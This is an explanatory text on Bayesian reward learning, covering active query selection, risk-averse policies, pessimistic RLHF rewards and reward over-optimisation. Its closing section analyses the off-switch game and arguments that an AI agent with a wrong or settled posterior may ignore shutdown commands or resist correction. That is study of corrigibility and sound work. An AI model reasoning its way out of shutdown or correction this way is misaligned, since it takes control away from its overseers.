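Choosing questions for what their answers would teach is called active learning. One criterion, volume removal, looks for a question whose answer will rule out as much of the posterior as possible, whichever way the person answers. With two possible answers, this favours questions where the learner thinks both are equally likely. Expected information gain also subtracts the part of that uncertainty that comes from the person's own noise:

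information gain = H(average of p(r)) − average of H(p(r)),

where p(r) is the chance of the first answer under the reward function r, and both averages run over the posterior. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. The subtraction separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as the variance decomposition in the first section did.

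After two motorway choices, the posterior for the three candidate reward functions was 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. The learner could now ask the traveller to choose between the roads again, or between the ferry and the road. Under the three reward functions, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the motorway in the first question is 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, and the probability of choosing the ferry in the second is 0.73, almost 0 and 0.50. The table also includes a traveller who has never been on a ferry and answers at random half the time, and a choice between two identical routes. The last column shows how much a single answer would improve the decision about taking the ferry.

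| Question | Chance of the less likely answer | Total uncertainty (bits) | Noise (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Value for the ferry decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway or coast road | 22% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Ferry or road | 45% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Ferry or road, half the answers random | 47% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Two identical routes | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

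The ferry question gives about three times as much information as the road question. If the traveller can't answer it reliably, the gain falls by about four fifths, even though the learner is slightly less sure what the answer will be. Volume removal would rank the four questions by the second column, so it would choose the identical routes. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that volume removal can have this flaw and shows that information gain avoids it with a similar amount of computation. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives a less extreme example, in which volume removal chose two robot movements that people could hardly tell apart.

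*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria on simulated users. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and significantly faster learning.

The last column of the table uses a different criterion, the expected reduction in regret, under which an answer has value only if it could change what the learner does. One more motorway choice would shift the posterior, but the learner would still decline the ferry. The half-random answer is also too weak to change that decision. Information about the reward itself is a reasonable goal if the learner will face many different decisions later, but a learner with only one task can ask about the situations where its planned behaviour might be badly wrong.

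The learner can estimate a question's information gain by averaging over posterior samples. With 100 samples and the 150,000 possible comparisons in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, each round requires 15 million predicted answers. This computation added only about two seconds per question for PreferenceEKF. In the same experiments, choosing questions by either of two simpler criteria, disagreement between samples or the entropy of the predicted answer, did not work better for PreferenceEKF than choosing them at random.

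### Asking for demonstrations

When the person gives demonstrations, the learner asks about a state and the person shows what they would do there. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner computes the value at risk, the high-percentile loss that Brown and Niekum used to judge policies, for every possible starting state and asks about the state where it is highest.

Brown and colleagues also let the robot show a short run of behaviour, which a person divides into good and bad parts. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, they compared their value-at-risk method with ARC, an earlier method that maximises information gain. ARC learned more per question, but each round took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for value at risk and 0.0015 for a random choice. (The last two times probably exclude drawing new reward samples.) The advantage over random questions was small.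 Brown and colleagues attribute this to the dense features, which made almost any state informative. In a grid with a barrier and few informative states, bringing the worst-case loss below 0.01 took 3.45 times as many demonstrations with random questions.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how several criteria for choosing queries can fail. One earlier method requests demonstrations from the state where the person's next action is most uncertain. In a "jail" state that nobody can leave, every action is equally good, so the person acts at random and the uncertainty never falls. The method therefore chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. The paper's two information-gain methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. Value at risk can favor a starting state because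 of a bad decision much later in the trajectory, where a question about a single action would be more useful.

Bajgar and colleagues aim for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning its expected loss is below ε with posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. In each state, the current policy's action can be at least as good as a given alternative, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by at least that much. Their method chooses the demonstration expected to give the most information about these comparisons, so it doesn't request demonstrations just to learn the exact reward of a state that the policy already avoids.

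They prove that with S states and A actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4h A²(A − 1)³ S / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where h, the initial uncertainty about the labels, is at most log(3) × S × A(A − 1). This was the first such guarantee for active learning from people who make mistakes, but it is far too loose to plan with. For 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment with 100 states and two possible starting states, a version of the method met the standard for ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 single-action answers. This version gave more weight to states that the policy visits often. Without that weighting, the method did about as well as value at risk. On 8 × 8 grids where the task could start anywhere, value at risk roughly matched the information-gain methods.

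All of these criteria depend on a trustworthy posterior. In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested three learners on random grids, where each used information gain about the reward to request up to 30 five-step demonstrations. QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk, the sampling method used as a reference. AVRIL stopped improving after 10 requests, probably because its uncertainty didn't change enough with new data to identify useful questions.

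They also tested QVIRL on the spacecraft-landing task, starting with one full demonstration and requesting 10-step segments from 100 candidate states. Over 10 runs, choosing requests by either information gain or value at risk did substantially better than choosing them randomly. No sampling reference was available for this task, so the result shows that the uncertainty estimates were useful but not that they were accurate.

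### Asking for comparisons of language model answers

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) was an early demonstration that active learning could reduce the feedback needed to train language models. It used an epistemic neural network and double Thompson sampling, which draws one reward function from the posterior and picks the answer it scores highest, then draws another and picks a second answer the same way. People then compare the two answers. The method reached high performance with far fewer questions than passive data collection. It favours answers that are plausibly the best, so it asks few questions about which of two bad answers is worse. This may explain why it succeeded when Gleave and Irving's method, which chose the comparisons with the most disagreement, had not.

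Cercola and colleagues combine the two goals. They draw from a last-layer Laplace posterior to pick a promising answer, then choose a rival by a score that combines the rival's own strength with the uncertainty about which answer would win. A coefficient α sets the balance, from 0 for uncertainty alone to 1 for strength alone. They tested this on a language model with 70 million weights, using another reward model in place of a person.

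| Comparisons | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The figures are the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. Every setting beat random pairs, but with 3,500 comparisons, choosing the rival for uncertainty alone gave the smallest gain, so much of the benefit may come from comparing strong answers. Accuracy with random pairs was slightly lower with more data, which suggests a single run is not very reliable.

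### When careful questions pay for their computation

Choosing questions is worthwhile if it saves more in human time than it costs in computation. Suppose a comparison takes 30 seconds, the person costs £20 an hour and the computer £2 an hour. Sixty comparisons then cost £10. In Zhou and Biyik's experiment, choosing the questions added 209 minutes to the MCMC runs, or about £7, so it would have to save 42 of the 60 comparisons to pay for itself. For PreferenceEKF it added 2.2 minutes, or about 7p, which is less than the cost of one comparison. If the person is a specialist at £200 an hour, choosing questions with MCMC needs to save only five comparisons.

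These sums do not include the time a person spends waiting for the next question. Averaged over 60 questions, the MCMC runs took 13 minutes per question and the PreferenceEKF runs about 12 seconds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that long waits may be impractical when the person is answering live. A learner can avoid them by choosing many questions at once, but it must then make sure the questions differ, because the most informative question and its nearest variants all score highly for the same reason.

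Random questions are a sensible default when most questions are informative, when the answers come from a mixed crowd, or when nobody has checked the posterior. Active learning is most useful when informative situations are rare. Most driving, for example, reveals little about what a driver would do in an emergency, so random questions would rarely cover one.

### When to stop asking

Brown and colleagues also use value at risk to decide when the robot should stop asking, which is when the 95th-percentile loss is below a threshold in every possible starting state. To make the threshold easier to choose, they suggest dividing the loss by the best possible return. If the best return is 20 and the 95th-percentile loss is 1, the robot is probably within 5% of the best possible performance. The ratio is meaningful only when the best return is positive and not close to zero.

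They tested the bound on a simulated table-setting task, where a robot learned where a person wanted a vase or a spoon. Averaged over 100 trials, the 95th-percentile placement error stayed above the actual worst error and came closer to it with more demonstrations. The PAC condition could serve as a similar rule, but it averages the loss over starting states, so it can allow a large loss in a rare starting state.

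Another option is to stop when no single question is worth the effort of asking, but this can end the questioning too early. After two motorway choices, one more answer about roads can't change the decision about the ferry, but three more motorway choices would. A learner that considers only the next question would assign no value to the first of those three questions.

Every stopping rule also depends on the model of the human. In the toll example, the learner might stop when its 90% interval is narrower than £2.50. If β were five times too high, it would stop after ten choices with an interval that excludes the true value of £6. With the correct β, the interval after ten choices would be £5.50 wide, and the learner would keep asking. Designers can check the model by setting aside some randomly chosen questions and comparing the answers with the learner's predictions. If the learner expects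 to predict 90% of 50 answers correctly, it should get about 45 right, give or take two. If it gets only 38 right, it should not stop yet, and its model of the person may need to change.

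## Choosing actions under the posterior

When the learner stops asking questions, it has to act on its current posterior. The ferry decision shows how much its choice depends on the rule it uses to score actions. Staying on the road is worth 0, so the learner books the crossing whenever the ferry scores above 0 under its rule. It could score the ferry by the most probable reward function alone, the posterior mean, the worst case among the candidates, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst 5% of the posterior.

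| Rule | Ferry's score after 2 motorway choices | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Posterior mean | −1.66 | +0.39 | +0.96 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −10 | −10 | +0.24 |
| Worst case | −10 | −10 | −10 |

After five choices, the seasick candidate r₂ has a probability of 5.6%, so it makes up all of the worst 5%. After ten, its probability is 0.35%. The other 4.65 percentage points of the tail come from r₁, and the average is (0.35 × (−10) + 4.65 × 1) / 5, or 0.24 when calculated with unrounded probabilities. The worst-case rule never selects the ferry, because choices between roads never reduce the probability of r₂ to zero.

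With infinitely many candidates, the worst case usually means the lowest value among the posterior samples, and that value depends on the number of samples. If the ferry's value had a normal posterior, the lowest of five samples would average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2. Running the sampler longer would make the learner more cautious even though the posterior hadn't changed.

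Acting on the posterior mean takes the least computation. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a risk-neutral agent with a fixed posterior needs only the mean reward, so it can discard the samples and solve a single planning problem. The rest of the distribution matters if the designer wants to guard against bad outcomes, if the agent can still learn, or if a person can still overrule it.

### How many samples each rule needs

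A policy's 5% CVaR, its average return over the worst 5% of the posterior, takes more samples to estimate than its mean return, because only 50 of every 1,000 effective samples fall in that tail. If the return has a normal posterior with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error from 1,000 effective samples is 0.032 for the mean and 0.078 for the CVaR. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about 6,100 effective samples, or about 21,000 for the worst 1%. At the speeds Bajgar and colleagues measured on a 144-state grid, PolicyWalk would take 17 days to draw 6,100 effective samples, and ValueWalk would take 78 minutes.

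Rare but severe candidates need even more samples. After ten motorway choices, a set of 1,000 independent samples contains r₂ 3.5 times on average. The learner books the ferry if r₂ appears four times or fewer, because the estimated CVaR is then positive, but stays on the road if r₂ appears more often, which is the wrong decision under this rule. It would make this mistake about 27% of the time with 1,000 samples and about 4% of the time with 10,000.

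### Balancing the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combined the mean and the CVaR in a method called BROIL. It looks for the policy that maximises

λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return,

where both terms are taken over the posterior. A λ of 1 gives the risk-neutral policy, and a λ of 0 considers only the tail. Brown and colleagues chose CVaR over the percentile bounds described earlier because finding the policy with the best percentile is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. A percentile also gives no information about how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

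For a finite set of samples, the CVaR is the largest value, over all thresholds t, of

t − average of max(0, t − Rᵢ) / (1 − α),

where Rᵢ is the policy's return under sampled reward function i and 1 − α is the share of cases in the tail. Suppose four equally likely samples give returns of −10, 0, 1 and 1, and the tail is the worst half. A threshold of 0 gives 0 − 2.5/0.5 = −5, which is the average of the two lowest returns, and no other threshold gives more. With this formula, the learner can search for the policy and the threshold together.

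The search is a linear programme. Its main unknowns are the occupancies u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return under each sample is then a simple sum, Rᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a). The programme maximises

λ × average of Rᵢ + (1 − λ) × (t − average of zᵢ / (1 − α))

under these constraints:

- zᵢ ≥ t − Rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample, so that zᵢ is the shortfall below the threshold;
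- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action;
- Σ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s, where the first sum runs over actions and the second over all earlier states and actions.

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The last constraint ensures that every visit to a state is either a start there or a transition from the previous state. Dividing u(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability of choosing a in s.

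Solving the programme on a 60 × 60 grid (3,600 states) took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop, excluding the time to draw the posterior samples. PolicyWalk needed more than twice as long to produce one effective sample on a grid of 144 states, so nearly all the computation goes into the posterior.

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a machine that passes through four stages of wear. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and defined the tail as the worst 1%. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it replaced them at random at the second and third stages and always at the last. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 had a slightly lower average return than the λ = 1 policy but a much better CVaR.

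Choosing randomly between policies is a form of hedging. If one policy returns −10 and +2 under two candidate reward functions and another returns +2 and −10, choosing between them by coin toss has an expected return of −4 under both functions. The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so an optimiser that picks the policy with the best average on those 20 will tend to overestimate that policy's return. A designer should therefore check the chosen policy on fresh samples.

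The second test used a grid of red and white squares with unknown costs. One demonstration suggested that white was better than red, but not by how much. When Brown and colleagues optimised only the CVaR of the return, the robot took a shortcut through a red square, because the longer route crossed white squares that might also be costly. They then kept the same posterior and changed only the baseline, measuring the return relative to the demonstrator's. With λ = 0, the robot now avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had visited only white squares and any high cost of red counted fully against the robot.

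BROIL also needs a posterior with an accurate tail, which fast approximations such as QVIRL may not provide.

### Pessimistic rewards for language models

The linear programme has unknowns for every state, which rules it out for language models. Developers instead adjust the reward of each answer and leave the training algorithm as it is. The algorithm usually maximises

average reward − τ × KL(trained model, original model),

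where the coefficient τ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model.

In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The two answers in the earlier ensemble example both had a mean score of 2.1. Under the minimum rule, they score 1.8 and −1.0. Under the variance penalty, with λ = 0.5 and the sample variance, they score about 2.08 and 0.14.

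The main experiments used five reward models with 44 million weights each, trained on the same data with different random seeds. A reward model with 7 billion weights stood in for the person. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final score from the large model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimisation occurred with the mean when the labels were noisy, but not with the minimum or the variance penalty. Generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

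Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or a variance penalty reduced it, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with τ = 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed τ = 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when training used the mean reward, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the language model to answers that the members scored similarly.

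In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human-labelled data. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On familiar data, their accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the two tasks with preference data.

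They compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one run. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the largest reward models beat the original language model 90% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% with a single reward model. This supports Gleave and Irving's suggestion that members should differ in pretraining, although repeating the pretraining takes a lot of compute. Among the rules for combining the members' scores, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall.

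The ensembles didn't prevent errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The choice of judge also affected how much over-optimisation Eisenstein and colleagues found. They found less when the judge was a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble than when it was a language model that had not been trained on them. A judge trained on the same data may share the ensemble's mistakes and so make a method look better than it is.

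### When uncertainty raises the reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the three ensemble rules from a single formula:

pessimistic reward = −τ log(average of exp(−r/τ)),

where the average runs over the posterior for one answer's reward. The derivation imagines an adversary who can replace the posterior with a worse distribution, at a price of τ times the KL divergence between the two. If τ is very large, the adversary can't afford any change and the formula gives the mean. If τ is close to zero, changes are almost free and it gives the minimum. For a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation u, it gives the mean minus u²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ).

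Another derivation treats the choice of an answer as a problem of Bayesian inference and gives the opposite adjustment:

optimistic reward = τ log(average of exp(r/τ)).

It shifts the rewards so the highest possible reward is 0, and assumes an answer with reward r counts as optimal with probability exp(r/τ). The exponential curves upwards, so a chance of a high reward raises the average more than an equal chance of a low reward reduces it. For a Gaussian posterior, uncertainty now adds u²/(2τ) to the mean.

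The table applies both formulas to the answer with widely spread scores (4.0, −1.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5), treating each score as equally likely. The last column uses the Gaussian version of the pessimistic formula.

| τ | Optimistic reward | Mean | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus u²/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.1 | 1.94 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 3.04 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 3.84 | 2.1 | −0.84 | −17.5 |

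Maximising expected reward alone would leave only the mean, without either adjustment. The optimistic formula adds an assumption about what counts as an optimal answer, and the pessimistic formula adds an adversary.

Whether Thompson sampling or pessimism is better depends on how the answer will be used. If a person will compare it with another answer before anyone relies on it, a bad answer does little harm and the comparison gives the learner useful information. Thompson sampling suits this case because it picks answers that might be the best. If the answer goes straight to a user, or training reinforces it thousands of times without a check, an overrated answer does more harm and pessimism is easier to justify.

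Setting λ to 1/(2τ) saves the designer from choosing it, but the result then depends heavily on the estimated variance. With five ensemble members and Gaussian rewards, the typical relative error of that estimate is √(2/4), or 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can strongly affect estimates of the full formula. They also warn that the Gaussian version becomes too pessimistic when τ is small. In the last row of the table, it gives −17.5, although no member scored the answer below −1.

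The formula can also give much larger penalties than the ones that worked in experiments. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 in some reinforcement learning runs, including with τ = 0.01, where the formula would give 50. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's coefficient to differ from τ and suggest that a hand-tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. But a designer who adjusts the coefficient separately has to choose a value again.

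### Discounting fragile updates

SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' method, changes the training updates instead of subtracting a penalty from every uncertain reward. For each prompt, the training algorithm generates several answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. A reward error does the most damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average.

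Ono and colleagues measure this risk with the Δ described earlier, which is small when the reward model's rating of an answer is fragile. They multiply the answer's update by

1 − ε/Δ,

where ε is a chosen quantile of the Δ values in the current batch. With ε = 0.5, an answer with a Δ of 2 keeps 75% of its update, and one with a Δ of 0.5 has no effect. At a Δ of 0.25 the weight is −1, so the algorithm reverses the update. The adjustment works in both directions, so an unusual answer that scored slightly below the average may become more likely.

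The table shows how often the trained models beat human-written reference answers, as judged by a larger model. The ensemble used the variance penalty with three reward models.

| Task and language model | Before reinforcement learning | Single reward model | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
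| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The exception was summarization with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO took about as long per training step as the standard algorithm (7.47 seconds versus 7.54 for Pythia 1B). It still needed a KL penalty, since the judge's scores collapsed when τ was 0.001.

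Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate, which would be much harder with a human judge. Their method also doesn't use a posterior, so its success doesn't measure the value of Bayesian inference.

### What pessimism gives up

The ensemble column supports the common objection that a pessimistic learner will reject good answers because they are unfamiliar. On all four summarisation models, the variance-penalised ensemble did worse than a single reward model with no penalty, and with Pythia 1B it did worse than no reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't a clean test of pessimism, because Ono and colleagues made the ensemble's members smaller to keep the total size similar, and some results come from a single run. On instructions, the ensemble did better than the single model but ended close to where training started.

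Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty reduces these estimates to 1.98 and 1, so the learner gives the familiar answer. If both original estimates were right, it would lose 1 unit of reward every time. It would never receive feedback on the unfamiliar answer, so the uncertainty about that answer would never fall. Sending such answers to a person for comparison, instead of discarding them, would avoid this.

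The low percentile in Breakout would have led a designer to reject the policy with by far the best score. Robots face the same problem. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

### The off-switch game

An agent can be less cautious if someone can stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a posterior over it. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, propose the action and wait for the person's response, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

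A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the posterior average of max(U, 0). The robot's incentive to wait is

average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0),

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

In the ferry example, the assistant could either book the crossing at once or propose it and let the traveller cancel. The table also includes a traveller who makes mistakes and allows the crossing with probability σ(βU), where β = 1.

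| Motorway choices seen | Book at once | Wait for a rational traveller | Wait for a traveller who makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

If the traveller is rational, the assistant always does best by waiting, but the advantage shrinks from 0.56 after five choices to 0.03 after ten. A traveller who makes mistakes would cancel 27% of the crossings they would have liked. The assistant would still wait for this traveller after six choices but would book without waiting after seven, because by then the good crossings lost to mistakes would outweigh the protection against seasickness.

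Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes acceptable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the child is unlikely to make a good decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance. The robot needs to be uncertain enough to have a reason to accept correction from a person who makes mistakes, but not so uncertain that it defers too often to be useful.

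The incentive to wait depends on a part of the posterior that approximations often represent badly. After five choices, it comes entirely from r₂, which has a probability of 5.6%. If an ensemble of five reward models works like five independent samples from this posterior, there is a 75% chance that no member penalises the ferry, and the assistant then has no reason to wait. A posterior that is too narrow has a similar effect, so an approximation that makes the learner overconfident can also make it less likely to accept correction.

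### When the posterior is wrong or settled

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the incentive to obey depends on a correct model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is. Carey presents scenarios in which errors in the programmed reward function remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

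The ferry example has this fault if the traveller wants speed but also gets seasick, because none of the three candidates fits such a person. After twenty motorway choices, the assistant is almost certain of r₁ and books the ferry. If the traveller cancels, the assistant can interpret this as a mistake, which has a probability of 27% under r₁, or as evidence for r₂. Even after the cancellation, the probability of r₂ is only about 1 in 22,000, so the assistant would see no reason to obey.

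Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience might require only that one small, verified module works correctly, not that the entire prior and reward function are right. Carey also describes problems with simple ways of doing this.

Another objection, the problem of fully updated deference, concerns an agent that has finished learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response to Russell's group at Berkeley from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The argument starts with an agent that is unsure which of several objectives is right and believes that people know. If people try to shut it down, it could infer that its current guess is wrong and let them take over. But by its own standards, it would do better to learn the right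 objective by observing people and then pursue that objective itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't make an agent defer to people, because an agent that can't learn more just maximises the average reward. Making the agent believe that human behaviour is uninformative wouldn't help either, because deference depends on people being likely to choose well under the right objective, and that makes their choices informative. According to the essay, an agent whose prior leads to the wrong objective after all the evidence would therefore behave much like one with a fixed wrong objective. It would also resist attempts to correct its prior.

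One reply is that people may know things about the world that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows a person's reward function exactly could choose a disastrous action because it lacks a key fact. A command to stop could supply that fact, but this gives the robot a reason to obey only as long as it believes the person might be better informed.

Another reply is that a posterior that has settled on the right reward function needs no further correction, as with the toddler in the car. The essay accepts that a prior that reliably led to the right objective would largely solve the problem, but argues that nobody knows how to write one. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the prior can include the right reward function and whether the model of the human lets the learner find it.

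*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will follow shutdown requests under four conditions. The agent must be able to infer a hidden variable in the model from its observations, it must control whether it shuts down, and it must know what the person has observed. The person must also never request a shutdown when continuing would be better. The agent can therefore still defer when it is no longer uncertain about the hidden variable, but the last condition is demanding, and the traveller who cancels 27% of good crossings doesn't meet it.
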